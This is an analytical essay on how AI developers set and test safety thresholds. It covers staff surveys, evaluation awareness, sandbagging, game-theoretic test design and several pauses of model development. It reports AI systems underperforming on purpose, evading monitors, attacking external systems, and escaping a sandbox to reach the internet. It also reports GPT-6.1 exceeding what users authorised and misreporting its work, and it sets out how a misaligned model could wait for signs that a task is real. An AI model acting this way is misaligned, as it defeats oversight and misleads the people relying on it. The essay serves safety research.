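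Still, people could criticise xAI's exception for its coding model because the company had published a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that most of the twelve developers it reviews use phrases such as "as appropriate" even for major decisions like pausing development. According to the review, this may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain, but it makes a company's decisions hard to predict and its promises hard to check. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that promised a score below 5 percent and released a model at 7 percent has plainly broken its promise, but one that promised to use its judgement can nearly always claim to have done so. The fine may therefore give developers a reason to avoid numbers.

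### Overall judgement and the Opus 4.6 survey

Most developers define their thresholds in words and weigh the evidence for each model. OpenAI, for example, has an internal Safety Advisory Group that approves the threat models behind its thresholds. OpenAI also treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, so a low score doesn't prove that the model lacks a capability. According to METR's comparison, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while people are still learning how to assess these risks.

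Flexibility is most useful when a test stops working, as several of Anthropic's did in February 2026. A model would cross the threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the limits on most of the automated tests. In one, it made a program run 427 times faster, while Anthropic equated a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work. The tests could no longer rule out that the model could replace a researcher, but they didn't prove that it could, because they consisted of short, well-defined tasks.

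Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. The survey asked whether three months of work on tools and scaffolding would more likely than not make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Some of the five who answered "likely" or "already" had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey, for example by doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The final count was 0 of 16.

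The company had not decided beforehand how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold. It expected a model over the threshold to get many positive answers, from most or all areas of its research.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults with the survey. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so staff who put the chance at 1 percent had to tick the same box as staff who put it at 40 percent. All 16 people could have believed that the chance was 30 percent, about six times the 4.8 percent from the cost-ratio rule, and the result would still have been 0 of 16.

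The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey opened by telling staff that it was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic followed up only with people who had given high answers. This could only lower the count, even if some of the other eleven had also misunderstood the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it had only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic also told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 0 of 15, with one answer missing.

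Sixteen colleagues also provide fewer than 16 independent signals, because they work with the same model and tools and hear each other's opinions. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, by the formula for similar benchmarks, their average would be about as precise as that of two independent people. Anthropic tried to widen the sample by including staff who were not heavy users of the model. That avoids relying on people whose work is unusually easy to automate, but people with less experience of a model also know less about what it can do. METR is sceptical about both groups because its earlier research found that developers are poor judges of AI's effect on their work.

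METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied largely on evidence from outside the survey, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. The later evidence wasn't available to Anthropic when it released the model in February.

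Zvi also thought the release was right, but complained that Anthropic now relied on "vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions". Anthropic described the case as weaker than for any earlier model and said it was in a "gray zone". It chose to publish a report on the model's sabotage risk, which its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. This precaution made the decision less dependent on the survey.

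The survey's main faults are easy to fix. METR recommends a larger sample, neutral wording, and letting staff give any percentage or at least choose an answer such as "<1%". Anthropic could also follow up with every respondent, or a random selection of them, and decide in advance what average probability would cross the threshold.

### A number that starts a review

A fixed numerical threshold is easy to check but can be based on the wrong measure or a faulty benchmark. People using their judgement can take new evidence into account, but they may be too lenient if they want to release the model. A developer can combine the two by requiring a review when a score reaches the threshold and using judgement to decide the outcome.

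Several frameworks already contain part of this. Under its framework, Microsoft checks leading indicators at least every six months and examines any model with frontier capabilities more closely. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, starts with benchmarks and tests a model in depth if they can't rule out a dangerous ability. G42 presumes a model is safe if it scores lower than another company's model that is definitely below the threshold. That saves work, but a model with average scores could still be unusually good at one dangerous task. Google DeepMind (2025) follows its early-warning tests with a "holistic" assessment of the risk.

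The review improves on the number only if it clears few enough dangerous models. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous. A low trigger flags all 50, along with 40 percent of the 950 safe ones, or 380 false alarms. A review then clears nine out of ten false alarms, leaving 38, but also clears five of the dangerous models. If a miss counts as much as 20 false alarms, the weighted error total falls from 380 to 138. If the reviewers clear 18 or more of the dangerous models, the total exceeds 380, and the developer would do better to act on every alarm without a review. Reviewers under pressure to release a model could plausibly be that lenient.

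For this reason, the developer should write down in advance who may override the number and what kind of evidence would justify it. If the review is inconclusive, the alarm should stand. Before the release, the developer should record the reasons for each override and the results that count against it.

Anthropic's virus trial shows how useful such a record can be. In earlier rounds, the company treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors as an important warning sign. It later lowered the limit to 1.8, which makes it harder for a model to trigger the warning. The change looks suspicious because the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had come fairly close to the old limit, with 5.6 errors. However, Anthropic published both limits and said the new one better reflects how hard it is to carry out a complex protocol in a real laboratory. Readers can see that Opus 4.6, at 6.6 errors, would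 have passed under either limit, so the change did not affect this decision.

Counting how often a developer overrides flags is a poor substitute for reading its reasons. In the example with 1,000 models, a good review clears 347 of the 430 flagged models, or about 81 percent. A developer whose reviews were that good would still clear all of its flagged models about a third of the time if it had five. By the time the count looked suspicious, a developer might have released several dangerous models.

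## What is a passed test worth if the model may be underperforming on purpose?

The methods for combining signals assume that the model performs as well as it can in every test. A sandbagging model underperforms on purpose. To do this only in tests, it also needs evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use.

A system can game a test without having a mind that makes secret plans, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when they recognised emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that a system only has to act as if it were reasoning strategically. A developer can even cause sandbagging by accident, for instance through training that suppresses a dangerous ability without removing it, as *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues,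 2025) explains.

### What a pass tells the developer

Suppose a test misses 10 percent of dangerous models and clears 95 percent of safe ones. Before the test, the developer thinks its model has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 are dangerous and 700 are safe. The test passes 30 of the dangerous models and 665 of the safe ones, so a model that passes has a 4.3 percent chance of being dangerous. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the limit is 4.8 percent. The model is just below it, so the developer can go ahead.

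Now suppose that 20 percent of dangerous models would sandbag and pass. Those 60 models pass, and the test misses 24 of the other 240 dangerous models, so 84 of the 749 models that pass are dangerous. A pass still lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 30 percent to 11.2 percent, but it justifies a release only if a miss is less than about eight times as bad as a false alarm.

The developer might respond by widening its safety margin. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a trigger low enough to falsely flag 30 percent of safe models would miss fewer than 1 percent of the dangerous models that don't sandbag.

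| Test | Chance of danger after a pass, no sandbagging | Chance of danger after a pass, 20% sandbag | False alarms among 700 safe models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 4.3% | 11.2% | 35 |
| Much lower trigger | 0.5% | 11.2% | 210 |
| Perfect test | 0% | 7.9% | 0 |

Lowering the trigger works very well against noise but doesn't help against deliberate underperformance, because a model that aims to score below the trigger can aim below a lower one too. Fewer dangerous models pass, but so do fewer safe ones, so the share of passing models that are dangerous stays about the same. A wider margin would help only against a model that held back by a limited amount. Even with a test that had no random error, a passing model would have a 7.9 percent chance of being dangerous, because the 60 sandbagging models would still pass.

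With the original test, a pass is not good enough if more than about 1.2 percent of dangerous models would sandbag. The developer therefore needs either evidence about how likely sandbagging is or a way to undo it.

A high score keeps its value, so sandbagging only weakens attempts to rule a danger out.

### How often models recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured evaluation awareness by asking 12 models directly whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. There were 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use. Each model answered up to five questions per transcript, such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need. Li and colleagues picked the questions that worked best for each model.

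The measure is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one without being prompted. But this assumes the models answer honestly, and a model that sandbagged on this test would look unaware. The real transcripts also came from public sources and may differ from a developer's own traffic.

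Other measurements count how often a model mentions being tested in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic saw this rate rise from 20 to 80 percent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such mentions in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. The rate was 50.6 percent at Astra's maximum setting. Apollo considered the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weak evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model mentioned being tested so often and Apollo had only three days to test it.

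More realistic tests arouse less suspicion. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra continue each one with simulated tools. Astra showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of them. That rate is far lower than in Apollo's tests, but higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.8 percent on the same tasks and the 0.76 percent in the original traffic.

These rates can miss awareness that a model never puts into words. Li and colleagues report that models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1 percent of the time, but don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of them. The measurements can also contradict each other. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, another commentary on a system card, Zvi notes that one of Anthropic's measures showed more awareness than in recent models and another showed less.

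According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it, and the evidence that recognition changes behaviour is mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested had little effect on the answers of open-weight models. Aranguri and Bloom found that such thoughts made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests, and Schoen and colleagues found that they made models less likely to take covert actions. Because the last two results concern good behaviour in safety tests, they are a reason to distrust a pass on a safety threshold, but they don't show that models hide abilities.

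### Do current models sandbag unprompted?

Sceptics have a good case that current models rarely underperform on purpose. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that in well-known demonstrations, researchers had practically asked the models to do so. In one, they told the model to give wrong answers where a right one might provide dangerous information. In another, they told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the questions right. Even this kind of pressure doesn't always work. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a case in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered giving wrong answers to stay under such a limit, suspected that its ethics were being tested, and submitted the correct ones.

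The evidence from 2026 fits this view. Astra could underperform without OpenAI's monitors noticing, but OpenAI had instructed it to underperform. The UK's AI Security Institute found no sabotage when it had Astra do AI safety research without prompting the model to misbehave. Training also mostly rewards high scores, and the cheating METR saw in GPT-5.6 Sol was meant to raise its scores.

If the sceptics are right, 20 percent is much too high an estimate for deliberate underperformance. At 1 percent, a pass in the example would leave a 4.7 percent chance that the model is dangerous, and the developer could still proceed. But the 1 percent has to hold for dangerous models, which would be more capable than most models tested so far, and newer models are better at recognising tests.

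The lack of observed cases is also weaker evidence if nobody would notice them. Anthropic had a model check 1,000 random transcripts from the dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and related models for sandbagging or refusals. Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to sandbag without ever saying so in its reasoning. Zvi objects that this may stop being true when the danger is greatest. Astra's result on instruction supports him, since it shows that a model can underperform without a monitor detecting it.

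### Undoing sandbagging instead of detecting it

Taylor and colleagues tested how well people can detect sandbagging. One team trained two models to underperform on certain tests and three harmless models with odd habits to serve as decoys. A second team, which wasn't told which models were sandbagging, had 160 person-hours to identify them by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and flagging all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

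After training on a single correct answer to a question from the test, both sandbagging models showed their full ability. Harmless models sometimes improved as well, so this was a poor way to detect sandbagging. But a developer with a capability threshold needs to know what the model can do, not whether it was sandbagging, so it can train the model briefly and use the higher score.

To bring the chance of danger in the example back to 4.8 percent, this training would have to work on about 94 percent of sandbagging models. It worked on both models tested, but with so few models the true rate could be as low as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models they trained to underperform may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for reasons of their own, which might resist the training. The two models shared a base model, and the tests had clear right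 answers, unlike many tasks an attacker would set. Still, the training takes little enough effort to do before any important test.

### When testing still deters a strategic model

Another approach, from game theory, is to design tests so that a model would lose more than it gains by behaving differently in them. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a company with an AI coding assistant that is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant for 10,000 real tasks only if all the test code is secure. An aligned assistant always writes secure code. In the simplest version, a misaligned one gains a point for every vulnerability it plants in real code and nothing otherwise.

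If a misaligned assistant planted vulnerabilities at a fixed rate of 1 percent, it would pass all the tests less than once in 20,000 attempts, so a pass would be nearly conclusive evidence against misalignment. But a strategic misaligned assistant that can tell tests from real tasks would always pass, so a pass would leave the odds of misalignment even.

The interesting case is an assistant that can't tell them apart and doesn't remember earlier tasks. It has to use the same probability of misbehaving, p, everywhere, and does best by maximising

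(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × p

Suppose a misaligned assistant plants a vulnerability in each task with probability p, and fails if it plants even one during testing. Its best p maximizes its chance of passing multiplied by its expected gain per real task. With 1,000 tests, that p is about 1 in 1,000. The assistant then passes 37 percent of the time and, once released, plants vulnerabilities in about 10 real tasks instead of all 10,000. If the odds of misalignment were even before testing, an assistant that passes still has a 27 percent chance of being misaligned. With 10,000 tests, the best p would fall to about 1 in 10,000, so the assistant would plant only about one vulnerability after release but would be no easier to catch, still passing 37 percent of the time.

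The restraint disappears if the assistant sometimes sees proof that a task is real. Suppose one real task in 100 contains something that never appears in a test. The assistant's best strategy is then to plant vulnerabilities only in those tasks. It passes every test, however many there are, and plants about 100 vulnerabilities. If the giveaways appear in tests instead, their absence suggests that a task is real. The assistant may then misbehave whenever it sees none, and a test without a giveaway can catch it.

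Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study a misaligned AI that would rather not be released than behave well. It gets −1 for a good action after release, R for a bad one, and 0 if the developer doesn't release it. If the developer requires a perfect record in N tests, the AI behaves well with probability

N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

With R = 1 and only ten tests, this is 45 percent, and the AI passes all ten about 4 times in 10,000. It is much easier to catch than the coding assistant because behaving well goes against its preferences. An AI that would rather be released and behave well than not be released would behave well all the time. So whether tests mainly catch the AI or mainly restrain it depends on its preferences, which the developer can't observe.

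Restraint alone is rarely enough when the harm is severe. In the model, releasing an AI known to be misaligned can pay off only if R is greater than 1/G, where G is the benefit of a good action divided by the harm of a bad one. If a bad action does 20 times as much harm as a good one does good, R has to exceed 20. Otherwise, the developer should use the tests to catch the AI.

Chen and colleagues show that this can work even if the AI gets hints about whether it is being tested, as long as every hint it might see in real use also appears in tests at some minimum rate. With enough tests, the developer will then almost certainly catch a misaligned AI. The coding assistant that waits for proof escapes detection because its hint never appears in a test. Test designers should therefore look for features of real use that are missing from all their tests, which may be easier than making every test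 convincing.

The developer's options also depend on whether the AI remembers earlier tests. If it does, the developer can keep it uncertain by drawing the number of tests at random. But the developer must then commit to releasing the AI after that number of tests, even if the developer knows that a misaligned AI would misbehave at that point. Without that commitment, the tests are useless in this model. If the AI doesn't remember earlier tests, the developer can catch a misaligned AI without such a commitment.

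Both models also assume that the tester recognises bad behaviour when it occurs. An AI that could make harm look like an honest mistake would do that instead, and more tests wouldn't help. Chen and colleagues leave out what happens after a failed test. An AI may be less restrained if it expects the developer to replace it with a model with similar goals.

The games are about misbehaviour, and they apply to hidden abilities only if the model loses something by hiding them. If a model would use its hacking skills on real networks but can't tell them from simulated ones, it has to risk showing those skills in the test. But a model that fails at every attack, in tests and in real use, never reveals those skills. It is harmless until someone steals it and restores the ability through training. Realistic tests don't expose this kind of model, so the developer has to try that training itself before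 relying on a pass.

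## What have developers done when they could not rule a threshold out?

When a developer can't show that a model is below a threshold, it can treat the model as if it were above the threshold, prepare for a later model that will be, restrict who may use the model, or stop work. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all faced this choice since early 2025. Most of the evidence comes from their own posts and system cards. A company that had the same doubts and did nothing would have little reason to say so publicly, so the record probably makes developers look more cautious than they are.

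### Precaution with safeguards, 2025 to early 2026

The first case was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in March 2025. The threshold was a critical capability level for help with high-impact cyberattacks, such as cutting attackers' costs by a factor of ten. Newman, Raman and colleagues report in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (2025) that Google found the model had passed the alert threshold below that level, and thought a revised version might reach the level itself within a few months. Google released the model, sped up its work on safeguards and began putting a response plan in place.

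The alert went off before the danger level was reached, as it should. But Google was still working on its plan at that point, and a few months is not much time, since installing the safeguards alone took three months in the earlier example.

Anthropic went further when it released Claude Opus 4 that May. It applied stronger safeguards, called the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, without having determined whether the model was over the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described this as a precaution, which its policy allowed. But the same policy required Anthropic to show that the model was safe, so it could not have released Opus 4 under the old safeguards without further evidence.

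The safeguards were ready because Anthropic had decided to build them when its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). They included classifiers, which check requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy a large model.

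Anthropic limited the filters' drawbacks by designing them to block extended help with building a weapon, not single facts that anyone can look up. It also said that it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Anthropic kept the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, described in the same system card, under the older standard.

OpenAI followed a similar pattern twice. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user, as High in biology as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Coulton's short news item *OpenAI* (2025) reported that in December the company was planning as though new models could pose a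 High risk in cybersecurity. Eight weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. So when OpenAI concluded on August 6, 2026, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, the doubt affected work already under way.

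OpenAI announced its response the next day. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Eleven days later, many of the paused workloads had not resumed, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

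OpenAI slowed down both because of the doubt about Astra and because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. After the attack, it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, of its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

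Meanwhile, OpenAI gathered more evidence on what Astra could do. The model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. All 20 had been disclosed between June and August. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

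On September 1, OpenAI declared the threshold met. Even that decision involved some judgement, because OpenAI's published examples cover only a few systems, while the definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems".

OpenAI released Astra two days later. Under its framework, a dangerous model can be released if the safeguards are good enough, so the pauses depended on the state of the safeguards more than on certainty about the model. The evidence for the safeguards was encouraging but incomplete:

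- Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. About one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, leaving the filters outside the model to catch it.
- In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI added a warning to the system card on September 9 that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.
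- Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, which OpenAI's monitors read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the model could sometimes evade the monitors in sabotage tasks when instructed to.

OpenAI released the model first to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying ChatGPT users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). It initially reserved the advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. Everyone else faced false alarms, including in work unrelated to security. If a monitor flags a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review it and continue, but a flagged task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains.

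Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, over its first chemical and biological threshold, which covers help to people with basic training, and under its second, which covers replacing rare specialists. Anthropic had been unsure whether Opus 4 crossed the first threshold. By Opus 5.5 that was no longer in doubt, and the main risk of missing a crossing was at the second threshold.

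### Models that fell short of a safety threshold

In the cases so far, the companies were unsure what a model could do, but with a safety threshold they can also be unsure how it will behave. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that OpenAI had made available to some of its staff. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures.

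OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, as Ray reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model went beyond what users had authorised and that, in some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, found it difficult to balance this persistence against staying within limits.

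OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, 50 days after it withdrew GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 had been due in October, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

It isn't clear that OpenAI had fully solved the problem of misleading reports in GPT-6.2, which was one of the two reasons for withholding GPT-6.1. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to "omit known obstacles" when reporting on its work. GPT-6.2 may do this much less often than GPT-6.1 did, or OpenAI may have accepted a weaker result the second time. Outsiders could tell which if OpenAI published a limit on the rate of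 misleading reports.

A poor result on an alignment test can also be a false alarm. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how they will be graded. In the study, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, even though one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the test helped to rank models. It could not give the actual rate of misbehaviour, which a fixed limit would require.

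### Reviews at every stage

On September 20, a research model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the account OpenAI published on November 18.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that a developer should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation, which means gathering evidence long before release. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now.

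The November account describes different protections for each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and keeps frontier training environments off the live internet. During internal use, staff can give a model access to the wider internet, company messages and code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment tests and monitoring. For public release, it adds protection against misuse by customers. IT之家 reports that OpenAI concedes that asking for safety cases throughout training slows its releases.

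Under this arrangement, a model that fails the review for public release may still be safe enough for a sealed research environment, so the developer can hold it at one stage without abandoning it. For example, OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model after withholding GPT-6.1. But the September escape shows that the sealed environment needs testing too.

### Suspicion, readiness and cost

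| Case | Evidence when the developer acted | Were the safeguards ready? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, cyber | Over the alert threshold | No | Release, faster work on safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4, weapons | Threshold not ruled out | Yes | Release with filters and tighter security |
| ChatGPT agent, biology | No definitive evidence | Mostly, after advance preparation | Release with safeguards |
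| GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber | Threshold not shown to be met | Mostly, after advance preparation | Release with safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, August | Threshold not ruled out | Not for all internal work | Pause of work that lacked them |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Threshold judged to be met | Yes, in OpenAI's judgement | Staged release, advanced cyber use restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, behaviour | Poor results in alignment tests | No | Release cancelled |
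| Network escape, September 20 | Actual breach | No | 11-day halt |

The table supports the idea that adding filters is an easier precaution than halting. In 2025 and early 2026, when the companies could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, they added safeguards and released it. OpenAI's two broadest halts, however, followed actual breaches. Anthropic kept its filters but withdrew its pledge to pause.

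Competition partly explains the difference. A developer with a filter can still sell everything the filter lets through, while a developer that halts falls behind its rivals. OpenAI said that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

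Safeguards can use a lot of computing power, though. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. At that rate, 55 days of monitoring use as much computing power as 11 days of the work. A permanent safeguard can therefore use more resources than a short halt, but it is easier to accept because the work continues and the resource use is spread over time.

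Some cases count against the hypothesis. On August 7, OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra within a day of concluding that it could not rule the threshold out. It may have been more willing to pause because it was already rebuilding its security after the Hugging Face attack. It also cancelled GPT-6.1 because of test results rather than harm to customers. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said it had decided this independently of any safety incidents.

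Whether a developer had safeguards ready explains these cases better than the type of response does. When Anthropic became unsure about Opus 4, it had safeguards it could switch on. When OpenAI became unsure about Astra, some of its research systems lacked the necessary isolation and monitoring, so the only immediate precaution was to stop using them. A halt like this lasts until the safeguards are ready, so a developer that prepares earlier needs a shorter one. There are too few cases to be sure of this explanation, and most of the halts come from one company.

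A halt is also easier if it is small. If OpenAI's monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. By November, according to IT之家, OpenAI also had a system that can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order.

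Suppose that pausing one training run for a day costs $100,000 and a breach would cost $10 million. The developer should then pause the run if the chance of a breach is above 1 percent. Halting 100 such runs for 11 days costs $110 million, which is not worthwhile to prevent a single $10 million breach, even if that breach is certain. But if all 100 runs have the same flaw and each could cause such a breach, the possible damage is $1 billion, and the halt is worthwhile if the chance of that damage is above 11 percent. After an escape through a flaw in the network settings, the developer therefore has to find out quickly which other runs have the same flaw.

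## How do a developer's own interests affect its thresholds, and who can check them?

A developer that writes its own thresholds and interprets its own tests also bears most of the losses from a halt, while others may bear much of the damage from a breach. This conflict of interest can distort a decision even if everyone involved is honest.

In the earlier example, a false alarm costs $50 million and a miss causes $1 billion in damage, so the developer should act once the chance of danger exceeds 4.8 percent. Suppose that $40 million of the cost of a false alarm falls on the developer and the rest on its customers, and that a miss would cost the developer $100 million in lawsuits and lost business. For the developer, a miss is then only 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm, so it does best to act only when the chance of danger exceeds about 29 percent. On the good network test, with an error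 of 5 points, it would set its trigger at 57 instead of 52.

The developer would prefer a trigger of 52 only if a miss cost it at least $800 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would contribute very little toward that amount.

### Shifting a result without a false statement

The easiest way for a developer to get a lower score on a capability test is to put less effort into drawing out what the model can do. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy in 2024, it found that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. Such gaps can occur unintentionally, because a team with a deadline will usually skip something.

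The developer also chooses the test date. It can test a version of the model from before the last weeks of training, or before its tools are finished. Anthropic disclosed in its review that one round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline because staff were improving the elicitation. It then extended the interval between tests to six months so that its testers wouldn't have to rush. The reason is sensible, but a longer interval needs a wider margin, and Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in the same revision.

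A third way is to choose among runs. The lowest of five equally noisy runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, or 5.8 points on the network test. A model exactly at the danger level of 60 has about a 5 percent chance of scoring below 52 in one run, but about a 25 percent chance of doing so at least once in five runs. The developer can report the lowest run and explain, perhaps correctly, that the other four had faults in their setup. Checking only the high scores for faults has a similar effect, as when Anthropic followed up only with the staff who had given high answers in its survey.

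If weak elicitation lowers the score by 4 points, an early test date by 3 and the choice of run by 5.8, a model that would otherwise score 60 will score about 47 on average. Each shift is smaller than the safety margin of 8 points, but their total of 12.8 exceeds it.

If a threshold is worded vaguely, a developer can reinterpret it instead of changing the evaluation score. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that his colleagues disagreed about whether the ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing model weights.

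Anthropic's standard at first explicitly excluded only those sophisticated insiders who worked for a state, which left it unclear whether the standard covered the others. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Karnofsky considers the stricter reading unrealistic in the time available. He may be right, but Anthropic chose the reading it could meet just when it had to meet the standard.

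### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

The pledge to pause development that Anthropic withdrew in February 2026 was always weaker than it sounded. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original text said the system of safety levels "implicitly requires" a temporary pause if safeguards fall behind. GovAI points to an escape clause in a footnote, which in the first version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the clause to cases where any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

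Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous, so it often could not show whether a model was safe or dangerous, and this uncertainty gave others little reason to act. Second, governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Third, some safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to build. RAND, a research institute, says the highest level of security it defines for model weights is "currently not possible".

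Karnofsky says that under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have forced the company to slow down or pause alone, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities and that its safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

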